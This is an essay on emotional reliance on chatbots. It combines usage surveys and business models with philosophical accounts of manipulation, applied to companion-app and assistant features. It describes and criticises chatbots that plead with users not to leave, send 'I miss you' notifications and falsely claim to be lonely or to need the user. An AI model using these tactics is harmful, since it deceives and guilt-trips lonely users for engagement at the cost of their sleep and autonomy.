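# Emotional reliance on chatbots: manipulation or responsiveness to user demand?

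## Daily emotional use of chatbots and two ways to describe it

Most people use chatbots for information or help with work, but some turn to them for comfort or company, or to calm down after a bad day. Researchers call this emotional reliance. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, define it as the extent to which people turn to an AI for emotional support and regulation, and they do not regard it as a problem in itself. People disagree about the companies' role in it. Some chatbots have features that bring people back every day. Critics call such design manipulation, which roughly means influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion. Defenders answer that the companies are selling what lonely or stressed people ask for.

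### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

A companion app is a chatbot sold for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika, which launched in 2017, is the best-known example. Its users choose a name and an avatar for their companion and decide whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) reports that Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to over 30 million by August 2024. Character.AI, another large companion app, lets users talk with characters from fiction, history or their own imagination. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chatbot offered for many tasks, from writing code to planning a holiday.

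In *All too human?*, the philosopher Henry Shevlin similarly reserves "Social AI" for systems whose main purpose is to meet social needs. He calls it indirect use when people treat a system with another main purpose as a companion. Under his definition, ChatGPT is not Social AI, although some users have found romance with it.

People use the two kinds of product in ways that overlap a good deal. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 people who spent more than three hours a week with either ChatGPT or Replika, and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some used ChatGPT as a confidant. Both groups liked the humanlike replies, as well as the constant availability and endless patience that no human friend can offer. Companies also combine the two kinds of product. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) describes the companion characters that xAI added to Grok, its general-purpose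 assistant.

### How many people, and how often

Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Its report on the survey, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 10% said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five said they use them for emotional support or advice. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation.

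None of these numbers measures daily emotional use. Pew found that about a quarter of US adults use chatbots every day, but its question covered every purpose, including work and search. The best source on the frequency of emotional use is British. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, taken before a month-long experiment. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% had used a product designed for companionship, while 68% had used a general-purpose assistant (presumably 68% of those who had used AI for these purposes). The sample matched the census, but everyone in it had agreed to talk to a chatbot for research, so the true shares may be somewhat lower.

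Other surveys give much higher numbers, mostly because they count more things. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". This includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these is entertainment, which two-thirds of the group had used it for. Only 20% of the group had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 32% to discuss their feelings, or about 5% and 9% of adult internet users. Those shares are close to Pew's. The products also match the British pattern, with 83% of the group having used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI.

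Young adults in Britain seem to be an exception. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that four in five people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, about half of those were regular users, and two in five had used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support. That last figure is about double what Pew found for Americans under 30, though some respondents may have counted a single chat.

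Perhaps one adult in 25 in Britain uses chatbots for emotional purposes every day, and most daily emotional use happens on products not marketed as companions. A debate confined to Replika and its rivals would leave out most of these users.

### How the products earn money

Companies charge for chatbots through subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. All three reward a user's return, but not equally.

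A subscriber pays the same fee for five minutes a month as for two hours a day, but the company's costs rise with use because every reply takes computing power. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) names these rising costs as a central pressure on companion apps. On a flat fee, the most profitable customer is someone who pays and seldom writes. But people cancel subscriptions they have stopped using, so the business gains from a bond that lasts until the next renewal date, and loses a little on each extra hour.

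Advertising ties income to use much more tightly. OpenAI shows ads on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid tiers, and its *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that advertisers can pay per view or per click, so each new conversation is another chance to show an ad. Free users may opt out of ads if they accept fewer daily messages, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports two limits on the incentive: OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as mental health. A conversation about grief should therefore earn no ad income directly, but the user may come back the next day to ask about running shoes and see an ad then. A columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought the promise about time spent was the hardest of OpenAI's pledges to keep.

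In-app purchases are one-off payments for extras, such as clothes for an avatar or a pack of additional messages. Under this model, a return visit earns money only if the user buys something. Frequent visits create more chances to sell, but the strength of the user's attachment probably matters more, because people spend money on a companion they are fond of.

Heavy use of a chatbot does not guarantee large profits, as Character.AI's history shows. *一家AI明星公司申请破产* ("An AI star company files for bankruptcy"; Liu, 2026) reports that the platform had more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it, but revenue running at only a little over $30 million a year, or about $1.50 per user. The company began to push subscriptions and advertising only in 2025, and it filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. In its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026),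 the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the court filings, the business could not have sustained itself even without its legal costs.

Heavy use had earlier helped Character.AI attract investors, though. When the company raised $150 million in March 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, Liu notes, it announced that users had sent its characters more than two billion messages, half of them in the previous month. Engagement, meaning the company's measure of how often and how long people use its product, can be worth a great deal to a young company that earns almost nothing from its users, and a firm may try to get users to return daily for that reason alone.

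### Training on user approval

Some of a chatbot's appeal is an unplanned result of how companies train the underlying model. Once the model can produce fluent text, the company collects judgements on its replies, either from paid raters who pick the better of two answers or from users who press a thumbs-up button. The company then repeatedly adjusts the model to make the preferred kinds of reply more likely. If people tend to prefer replies that flatter them or sound fond of them, the model becomes more flattering and sounds fonder, even though nobody instructed it to. Kirk and colleagues point out that this approval comes from brief, isolated exchanges, while people go on to use the product for months. Replies that please someone in a first conversation may not serve them well over that time.

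Chatbots have become warmer. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on approval would explain the rise, but so would a deliberate choice by companies to give their products friendlier personalities, and the scores alone cannot distinguish between the two.

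### Five design features

Whether a product manipulates people or serves them depends on the details of its design, and a single product may do both. Most of the dispute is about five features.

A user writes that she is going to bed, and the chatbot replies that it will be sad without her and asks her to stay a little longer. The reply works against a decision she has already made.

(b) The chatbot sends an "I miss you" notification to the user's phone hours after their last conversation. He did not ask for it and was doing something else.

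(c) The chatbot has a warm tone and remembers past conversations by default, so a user who never opens the settings gets both. It greets the user kindly and asks how Tuesday's job interview went. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, lists memory among the ways designers deepen engagement. Memory also saves people from telling a painful story twice.

(d) The chatbot claims to need the user, telling him that it gets lonely or that he is all it has. Shevlin thinks it highly unlikely that existing systems have conscious mental states, and if they don't, the claim is false. It can still influence users. Cheong and colleagues cite earlier research on Replika users who felt obliged to look after their chatbot's feelings.

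(e) Someone who is trying to drink less sets up a daily check-in by asking an assistant to message her at nine every evening to ask how the day went. She chose the hour and the subject, and she can cancel it.

A company that looks only at its engagement figures could not tell the check-in from the "I miss you" notification, because each counts as one more user who opened the app that day.

Specialists disagree on how to classify such features. Cheong and colleagues asked thirteen researchers at a 2025 workshop to map the chatbot properties that encourage emotional reliance and to mark each as deliberate or a by-product. The group classed instant replies and emotional consistency as deliberate and most technical methods, including training on approval, as by-products. It placed maximising engagement near the border between the two. When asked what companies should switch off, the participants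 flagged only a few properties as clear risks, mainly humanlike self-presentation and flattery. Some objected even to switching those off, arguing that users should be free to choose an emotionally responsive chatbot.

### Two descriptions of the same habit

That objection belongs to the view that the company is meeting a real need. People were lonely, anxious or without anyone to talk to at night long before chatbots existed, and on this view a product that helps them is doing what it should. Many users describe it this way. In the Elon survey, 59% of companion users agreed that AI gives them the support they need, and 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to it, while 16% said they often or sometimes feel worse. One respondent, isolated by poor health, relied on AI for a social life. Most companion users don't seem to be dependent on it, since 59% would rather talk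 to friends or family and 36% would not miss their personal conversations with AI at all. More than a quarter had also shaped the product themselves by giving their chatbot instructions on how to treat them.

In the rival description, the company creates the need and then exploits it. A person who would have phoned a sister or gone to sleep learns to open the app instead, and the more often this happens, the more natural it feels. Kirk and colleagues suspect that AI optimised for immediate appeal may set up self-reinforcing cycles of demand, and they designed their experiment to test whether such a cycle forms. Some users have noticed signs of this. In the Elon survey, 27% said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, 35% that it agrees with them too much, and 6% that it discourages them from talking with other people. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI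 chatbots for mental health support* reports a Pew survey from June 2026 in which 39% of US adults said that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the opposite. Among adults under 30, the group most likely to seek emotional support from a chatbot, Pew Research Center found that 49% expected harm.

These surveys cannot show which description is right. Users would probably be satisfied whether the product met a need they already had or created a new one and then met it. Public pessimism is weak evidence of manipulation, because most people who expect harm do not use chatbots this way themselves. Choosing between the descriptions would require comparing how users fared with how the same people would have fared without the product, or with a less warm version of it.

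Both descriptions can also apply to the same user. A widower may sleep better because he talks to a companion app every evening, and the same app may send him notifications that turn one conversation an evening into four. He was lonely before he installed the app, but it may now be causing some of his wish to talk. One respondent in the Elon survey seems to have held both views, writing that AI does not care about its users but is "good at making me feel like it does".

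## What makes an influence manipulative

Rational persuasion offers people reasons they can weigh, and coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative. Much influence does neither, including charm, nagging, flattery, advertising and dressing well, and few people would condemn all of it. An account of manipulation has to identify which influences of this kind are manipulative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) is the standard guide to attempts to say what makes an influence manipulative. Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry and revised it in March 2026, has defended two of the competing accounts himself. He separates the question of how to identify manipulation from whether and why it is wrong, though an answer to one limits the answers to the other. For example, someone who counts every influence besides persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and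 who thinks manipulation is always wrong, must conclude that people may influence each other only by argument, which hardly anyone believes.

Philosophers test a definition of manipulation by looking for cases that almost everyone would call manipulation but that the definition excludes, or innocent cases that it includes.

### Hidden influence and the guilt trip

Sunstein's *Manipulation* begins with an experiment Facebook ran in 2012. For a week, the company altered the feeds of 689,003 users to find out whether this changed the emotions they displayed. Some saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. If this was manipulation, a natural explanation is that the users did not know it was happening.

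Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, build their definition on that idea. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Persuaders and coercers, by contrast, act openly. People who find out they were manipulated feel played, because they did not understand their own motives at the time. On this account, a nutrition label is not manipulative, but a cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level, knowing that diners tend to take what they see first, plausibly is.

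But some manipulators hide nothing. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill describes Janice, who has booked a trip to Brazil. Her father Mike thinks she should save her money. Over a weekend he tells her repeatedly that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, until Janice feels so guilty that she cancels. Most people would call this manipulation, even though Janice may know exactly what her father is doing and still give in to the guilt.

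In reply, Susser and colleagues say they suspect that people like Mike are usually trying to hide their tactics and failing. Once Janice notices Mike's tactic, she can take it into account like any other fact when she decides. Mike may then be a manipulative person, but strictly speaking he has not manipulated her.

Some manipulators never try to hide what they are doing. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows a case from Moti Gorin about two colleagues competing for a promotion. One is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, and he makes no secret of his aim. After a stressful event she relapses, her work suffers, and he gets the job. Klenk adds a digital example, in which a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had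 not planned to have children, and although she knows exactly why the advertisements appear, she begins to reconsider.

Klenk also objects that if an influence must stay hidden to count as manipulation, the same sales patter manipulates one customer but not a more alert one who sees through it. Targets could then prevent manipulation by paying attention. Perhaps they would even have a duty to, which puts some of the blame on the wrong party. Governments might conclude that they should educate the public and leave the manipulators alone.

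Manipulation does not seem to require secrecy, though secrecy may make it more effective and often more objectionable. Some philosophers have tried to save the view that it does by requiring only that the manipulator's intention be hidden. But a teenager who nags for a new phone can be manipulative even though the intention is obvious. Whether secrecy is necessary matters for chatbots because much of what they do to keep a user talking happens in plain words on the screen.

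### Trickery, and emotions that fit

Noggle's first account, from 1996, explains the guilt trip without appealing to secrecy. Beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. A belief should be true and relevant, a desire should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and an emotion should draw attention to whatever is most important in the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. The model is Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs that lead to baseless jealousy. Mike does something similar to Janice on a smaller scale by making her feel far guiltier than a holiday warrants.

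Barnhill compares the guilt trip with a second case, in which Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Mike spends the weekend telling her that she did wrong and should give it back. She feels very guilty and returns the money. Mike has not manipulated her, because an embezzler ought to feel guilty.

An appeal to emotion is not necessarily manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may tell a smoker nothing new, but fear is a sensible response to them. Noggle uses the term "non-rational counselling" for cases like that of a speaker who vividly describes the plight of starving children so that listeners will give the suffering its proper weight. The same emotion or sensation can be a good motive for one act and a bad one for another. The smell of fresh cookies is a good reason to buy cookies but a poor reason to buy a house. In Barnhill's view, someone who bakes just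 before an open house manipulates the prospective buyers, while a baker who sets a tray in the shop window does not.

For chatbots, the test is whether the user's feeling fits the facts. A man who feels guilty about leaving a lonely friend is responding to the friend's loneliness, but the same guilt about closing an app has no basis, because the app cannot be lonely.

Barnhill thinks that the account is too broad. She requires the influence to act directly on beliefs, desires or emotions, which rules out slipping someone a drug. She also excludes simply overpowering a person's will and plain lying, though Noggle counts lying as manipulation. In one of her examples, an adviser tells a president that a tough decision will help him win re-election. The adviser may feed an excessive self-interest, which is a failing, but he seems to be advising the president, not manipulating him. She therefore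 counts only shortfalls that typically go against the person's own interest, or are likely to do so in the circumstances. People can still manipulate someone for that person's good, as in her example of a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes the heart medicine he needs.

Philosophers also disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle used the influencer's, by analogy with lying, which depends on what the liar believes. In a later version of Barnhill's example, which Klenk quotes, Mike sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel terrible for worrying her parents. By Noggle's standard he is no longer manipulating her, which seems wrong, and some philosophers prefer an objective standard for this reason. The choice could decide disputes over companion apps, because a designer may honestly believe that it is good for lonely people to spend their evenings with the product and that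 they ought to feel bad about neglecting it.

Even by an objective standard, some manipulation involves no trick. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Mark, a horrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. If Mark means it, Carola's belief is true and her alarm is fitting, but he is still manipulating her.

### Pressure

Emotional blackmail fits better with the idea that manipulation is pressure too weak to be coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of this idea in their 1986 book on informed consent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that he needs the drug and could refuse it, but he takes it because refusing would be awkward and he wants to stay on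 good terms with the doctor.

Pressure can't be the complete definition of manipulation, because Iago manipulates Othello without putting any pressure on him. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure say only that it is one kind of manipulation, and even that may be wrong. Barnhill imagines two shoppers who grab the same cheap coat. One glares and says, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" The other does not expect violence but lets go anyway. Barnhill calls this pressure, which falls short of coercion, intimidation. She thinks it differs from manipulation because it overpowers a person's resistance rather than undermining it.

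Joel Rudinow had already combined trickery and pressure in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. In his example, a man is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife tries to seduce him so that he will stay home. He accuses her of manipulating him, and she admits it at once. This either-or definition covers far more cases than either half alone, but it does not explain why two such different methods should both count as manipulation.

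### Reasons, and indifference to them

One thing manipulative influences may share is their effect on how a person responds to reasons. Gorin defines manipulation as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. In Massimo Renzo's more detailed account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Barnhill's patient is an example of the second outcome, because he has an excellent reason to take his medicine but takes it to please the nurse. Renzo stresses that the manipulator does not disable anyone's ability to reason. The patient still makes up his own mind, and the nurse relies on his doing so.

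Both definitions then depend on which reasons count. A woman chatting at midnight has a reason to sleep and, if she is lonely, a reason to want company. Whether a chatbot that keeps her talking has made her fall short depends on how those reasons compare, and neither definition ranks them. Gorin's wording may also cover too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of dressing up for an interview against a related view, and it seems to apply here as well. The applicant wears a good suit for the effect, knowing it is hardly evidence of what they are like from day to day, and almost nobody would call that manipulation.

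Klenk thinks that philosophers have concentrated too much on what manipulators want and too little on what they fail to care about. In *(Online) Manipulation* he calls manipulation careless influence. It has two conditions:

- The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- The manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

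A careless influencer, in this sense, may plan every word but would have chosen the same words even if they showed the listener no reason. Klenk compares this with bullshitting as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines it, which is talking without regard for whether what one says is true. In his most telling example, a politician gives voters sound arguments for protecting the environment only because those arguments win votes, and cares nothing about the environment. Nobody has tricked or pressured the voters, and their reasons are good ones, but something still seems wrong with how the politician treats them.

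This definition suits online products better than the others do. A company that tests two farewell messages and keeps whichever makes more people stay shows the disregard that Klenk describes. But the definition also covers much else. Parents of small children, lovers and bantering friends all influence people without bothering about reasons, and Klenk accepts that this is manipulation. He uses the word neutrally and judges whether manipulation is wrong by the norms of each setting. Barnhill's innocent baker probably counts as a manipulator too, if she would have used any smell that sold cookies.

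### A single mistake or a loose family

Noggle and Shlomo Cohen each published a book about manipulation in 2025, and they disagree about whether it can be defined. De Marco and Davies edited a debate between the two for the *Journal of Practical Ethics* and introduce it in *Manipulation*.

Noggle now says that manipulating people means influencing them by getting them to make a mistake. Trickery leads to a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Pressure leads people to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. An example is a student who thinks smoking is stupid but takes a cigarette because his friends will jeer if he refuses. Noggle's definition gives a single account of the two kinds of influence that Rudinow listed as alternatives.

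It works only if people who give in to manipulative pressure are always acting against their better judgement, but Carola may judge it best to eat a bad lunch to stop her husband, Mark, from hurting himself. Faden, Beauchamp and King's patient might likewise sensibly decide that the doctor's goodwill is worth taking a pill for. Noggle could answer that Mark and the doctor are not manipulators, but their cases are two of the standard examples of manipulative pressure.

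In *Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that several features count towards it but none is required. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of these features, the influencer gets into the target's head and intends to operate the target rather like a machine. The influence exploits psychological vulnerabilities, is not transparent, has effects the target does not want, and departs from what people would expect in the situation. Most of these features come in degrees, so cases range from clearly manipulative to clearly not manipulative, with no border in between.

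A cluster account of manipulation is attractive after so many counterexamples to other definitions. Barnhill considered a similar idea of Felicia Ackerman's and joked that she would adopt it if her audience raised seventeen counterexamples to her own account. But a cluster account doesn't settle the borderline cases, which are the ones people mostly argue about. For some purposes that may not matter. Barnhill has since suggested that applied ethicists should identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is good enough for a law against the worst kinds of manipulation.

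### The five features under each account

The table applies each account to the five design features. It assumes that the chatbot has no feelings and that the company knows what each feature does and keeps it for that reason. Some philosophers do not think manipulation requires that knowledge and motive, and *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* argues that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions.

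| Account | (a) Goodbye plea | (b) "I miss you" notification | (c) Warm tone and memory by default | (d) Claim to need the user | (e) Check-in the user set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Only if she believes in the sadness or cannot see the aim | Only if he believes it or cannot see why it came | Perhaps: she may not notice how much the warmth affects her | Yes, if he believes it: deception is a hidden influence | No: she knows what it does and why |
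| Trickery | Yes: pity or guilt with no object | Yes: a false suggestion that someone is waiting | No, unless it leads her to think that the chatbot cares | Yes: a false belief and a baseless sense of duty | No: it draws attention to something she values |
| Pressure | Yes: leaving now feels unkind | Slightly: he can swipe it away | No: leaving costs her nothing | Yes: leaving feels like abandonment | No: she can cancel it freely |
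| Interference with reasons | Yes: an imaginary reason competes with sleep | Yes: an imaginary reason to come back | Depends on whether it obscures her reasons to stop | Yes: an imaginary need competes with his own | No: it helps her act on her own reason |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if the company wants only a longer chat | Yes, if the company wants only a return visit | Yes, if chosen only for return visits; no, if chosen to help her think | Yes, if the company wants only attachment | No: its purpose is to remind her of her reason |
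| Inducing a mistake | Yes: misplaced guilt, or staying against her judgement | Yes, if the false suggestion brings him back | No, unless she mistakes warmth for care | Yes: a false belief | No: it helps her avoid a mistake |
| Cluster of features | Strong case: exploits kindness, with an unwanted effect | Fairly strong: exploits loneliness, unasked | Weak: people expect friendly service | Strong: exploits kindness and is untrue | Hardly any of the features |

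Only the check-in gets the same verdict in every row. It influences the user and may make her a little uncomfortable on a bad evening, but she knows its purpose and it serves one of her own goals.

Nearly all the accounts, by contrast, count the goodbye plea as manipulative. It is Barnhill's guilt trip with a chatbot in Mike's place, and the user, like Rudinow's poker player, is already leaving. She has just said that she is going to bed, so we know what she thinks best. The result is unclear only on the hidden influence account. If she believes the chatbot is sad, the plea deceives her and counts as manipulation. If she knows it is not sad, sees that the company wants her to stay, and stays anyway because she feels mean, the plea does not count as manipulation. That result is more a problem for the account than a defence of the plea, because the account had already failed to handle a guilty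 person who sees through a guilt trip.

A user may laugh at the message and put the phone down. Barnhill uses "manipulation" only for attempts that succeed, so by that definition the company has only tried to manipulate her. Noggle's 1996 definition also includes failed attempts. A regulator would probably prefer Noggle's usage, because the company sends the same message to everyone and cannot know in advance who will laugh.

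The verdicts are much the same for the chatbot's claim to need the user. If the notification said only that yesterday's conversation was still open, it would suggest nothing false and exert almost no pressure, so most of the "yes" entries in its column would disappear. Klenk's "yes" would remain because he asks why the company sent the notification.

The accounts disagree about when a warm tone is manipulative. A kind reply to a user who has had a bad day is not in itself a trick, the comfort she takes from it may fit her situation well, and she can leave whenever she likes. Under the trickery account, the tone becomes manipulative only if it leads her to believe that the chatbot cares about her, which will happen with some users but not others. Under Klenk's account, the answer depends on why the company chose the tone, not on what she believes, so one of two products with identical wording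 could be manipulative and the other not. Under Renzo's account, it depends on how the warmth affects her other reasons. It might help her think clearly about a quarrel with her sister or make the quarrel easier to forget.

A chatbot must have some tone, but a company can still choose one for bad reasons or a bad effect. A warm default is not manipulative in itself, but the need for some default does not make it innocent. A company could object that picking a tone cannot be manipulation because some tone is unavoidable. Defenders of nudges, the small changes in how a choice appears that steer people without removing options, argue in the same way that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded underground train, who is bound to bump into other passengers but is not entitled to bump a rival for a job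 out of the door just before it closes.

### How wrong manipulation is

Calling an influence manipulative normally implies criticism, but most philosophers agree with Allen Wood that the definition of manipulation should leave open whether it is wrong. Wood argues that if "manipulation" meant wrongful influence, people would have to decide whether an act was wrong before they could call it manipulation, so the word could no longer help them decide.

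Very few people think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Even if that is justified, manipulation may still be pro tanto wrong, meaning there is always a moral reason against it, which other reasons can outweigh. The interrogator would then have a moral reason to use an honest method if one would work just as well.

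A weaker view is that manipulation is only presumptively wrong, so the presumption can lapse and leave no wrong to outweigh. On this view, a footballer who feints to the left does nothing wrong, and neither does a playwright who makes an audience cry. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that manipulation is presumptively wrong and, where the presumption does not lapse, pro tanto wrong. Parmer's *Manipulation in Work and Play* describes the difference as one between exceptions, which outweigh a wrong, and exemptions, which undercut it.

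Baron's combination fits the chatbot cases well. Someone who chats with a brooding vampire on Character.AI has asked for a drama, so when the vampire begs her not to leave him, the presumption may lapse, as it does in a theatre. Someone who turns to a general-purpose assistant for comfort after a funeral has not asked for a drama, so the same plea from the assistant needs a justification. Longer sessions do not justify it.

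In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong. He first argues that it is not pro tanto wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He then argues that it is not inherently bad either, because social life depends on it. People often use non-rational means to calm a nervous guest or get past an awkward moment, when argument would only make things worse.

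The first step has a gap, since every case of manipulation could have some wrong-making feature even if no single feature is common to them all. Cohen therefore needs cases with no such feature. The nervous guest is a plausible one, but partly because Cohen's concept of manipulation is so broad. Someone with a narrower concept, such as Barnhill, could say that the host helped the guest feel what fits the occasion and so did not manipulate anyone. The disagreement is then largely about what the word "manipulation" means, and both sides can still object to a chatbot that begs people not to go to bed.

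### Where the wrong lies

Harm is the simplest explanation of why manipulation is wrong, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because manipulation sometimes benefits its target and can still seem wrong. A user who loses half an hour's sleep every night because a chatbot pleads with them not to leave is worse off, and a company with millions of such users has done a good deal of damage. But Barnhill's patient is healthier for having taken his medicine, and he might still reasonably resent how the nurse got him to take it.

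Many philosophers say that he has lost some autonomy, the ability to run his life by his own judgment. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) connects this with a practical concern. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so an outsider who overrides their choice will often choose worse. The user going to bed knows she has an early shift, but the designer who wrote the plea does not.

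Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy explains much about what is wrong with manipulation. She argues that manipulators leave their targets to make their own choices, and usually rely on them to do so. She also argues that some manipulation is benign or even valuable, with romantic love as her main example. One reply is that people who act on false beliefs or under pressure are less able to achieve the ends they have chosen, and that this is a loss of autonomy even though they are still choosing.

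Manipulation that supports a person's own decision is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a friend who manipulates a woman into staying away from an abusive partner she has left but is tempted to go back to. The nine o'clock check-in could become similar. Suppose the assistant began to tell the user how hurt it would be if she had a drink. The message would still support her goal and might work better than a plain question, but it would also be a guilt trip. If a plain question would do, the assistant should ask that instead. The autonomy explanation can account for this case only if we accept that the message reduces her autonomy for the moment while protecting it in the long run.

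On a third view, the manipulator treats a person as a thing to operate. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may use a person merely as a means. Renzo says, more precisely, that manipulators use people's own capacity to act for reasons to serve the manipulators' ends. This describes the goodbye plea well. The plea works only on users who do not like to leave others unhappy, and the company profits from their consideration for a being that does not exist. The view also covers manipulation that does no harm. Of the three explanations, it seems to best capture why people feel insulted when they find out they were manipulated.

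Other proposals are narrower. Patricia Greenspan thinks that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the two parties, so the same words can be acceptable from one speaker and not from another. A company that sells its product as a friend would then have to meet some of the standards of friendship, such as not begging the user to stay up every night. Noggle (2025) argues that manipulation is wrong because the mistakes it leads people to make are bad. Critics reply that mistakes are not bad in the right way, since people who discover they were wrong about something do not usually feel violated.

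Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, and that "nothing over and above" that infringement makes it wrong. Her examples of permissible manipulation come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games. *Manipulation in Work and Play* replies that the morality of such tactics is disputed. It also argues that even if they are permissible, the conventions of competition could explain why, and manipulation would remain wrong by default elsewhere.

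If Gibert is right, calling a chatbot feature manipulative does not help show that it is wrong, and critics must name the right that each feature infringes. The claim to need the user is false, so it may infringe a right against deception. An unwanted notification might infringe a right to be left alone. It is hard to think of any right that the warm tone infringes. The goodbye plea is the best test of Gibert's view, because a company could remove the falsehood and keep the pressure. For example, a chatbot might write every night that most people stay a little longer and that it would be a shame to stop now. If that is still wrong, Gibert has to identify a right that it infringes, and there must be reason to believe in that right apart from its use in explaining this case.

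## Persuasion, nudges and dark patterns in companion chatbots

Interface designers and consumer researchers have their own terms for influence on users. They start with the interface and ask how its design affects users' choices, so their categories are often easier to check than philosophers' definitions of manipulation.

Suppose a woman has told a chatbot that she wants to be asleep by midnight, and at half past eleven she is still typing. The chatbot could mention the time and her early shift. That is honest persuasion, because it gives her a true and relevant reason and lets her weigh it. The app could also dim its screen at that hour unless she changes the setting. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term, would call this a nudge. It steers her mostly through inertia, and she can easily override it. Or the app could display a large button for continuing and put the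 option to leave in small grey print, which would be a dark pattern.

Harry Brignull, a British designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for website features that trick people into doing things they did not intend, such as buying travel insurance because the airline had ticked the box for them. Many researchers now say "deceptive pattern" instead.

Nudges and dark patterns draw on the same psychology. An employer who enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out relies on inertia, just as the airline does with its pre-ticked box. The box is also a nudge by Thaler and Sunstein's definition, since the traveller can untick it. The two designs differ in whose interests they serve and in how people react when they notice them. Most employees who discover the pension default will probably leave it alone, but the traveller will want the money back.

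In 2021 Arunesh Mathur, Mihir Kshirsagar and Jonathan Mayer compared the many definitions of dark patterns and found that they had no single concern in common. They listed six attributes instead. A design may be:

- asymmetric, if it makes one option harder to take than another
- restrictive, if it removes an option that people should have
- covert, if it conceals how it steers them
- deceptive, if it gives them false beliefs
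- information-hiding, if it buries or delays something they need to know
- unequal in its treatment of different groups of users.

These attributes only describe a design. To judge whether to condemn it, the three considered its effects on the user's welfare and autonomy, on society and on the aims of regulation.

A single pop-up can contain both a nudge and a dark pattern. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the US civil-liberties group the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes one that ChatGPT sometimes displays during long sessions. It suggests a break, which is a nudge in the user's favour. But its layout is asymmetric in Mathur's sense, because "keep chatting" is a large black button while the option to leave is a line of plain text that reads "This was helpful".

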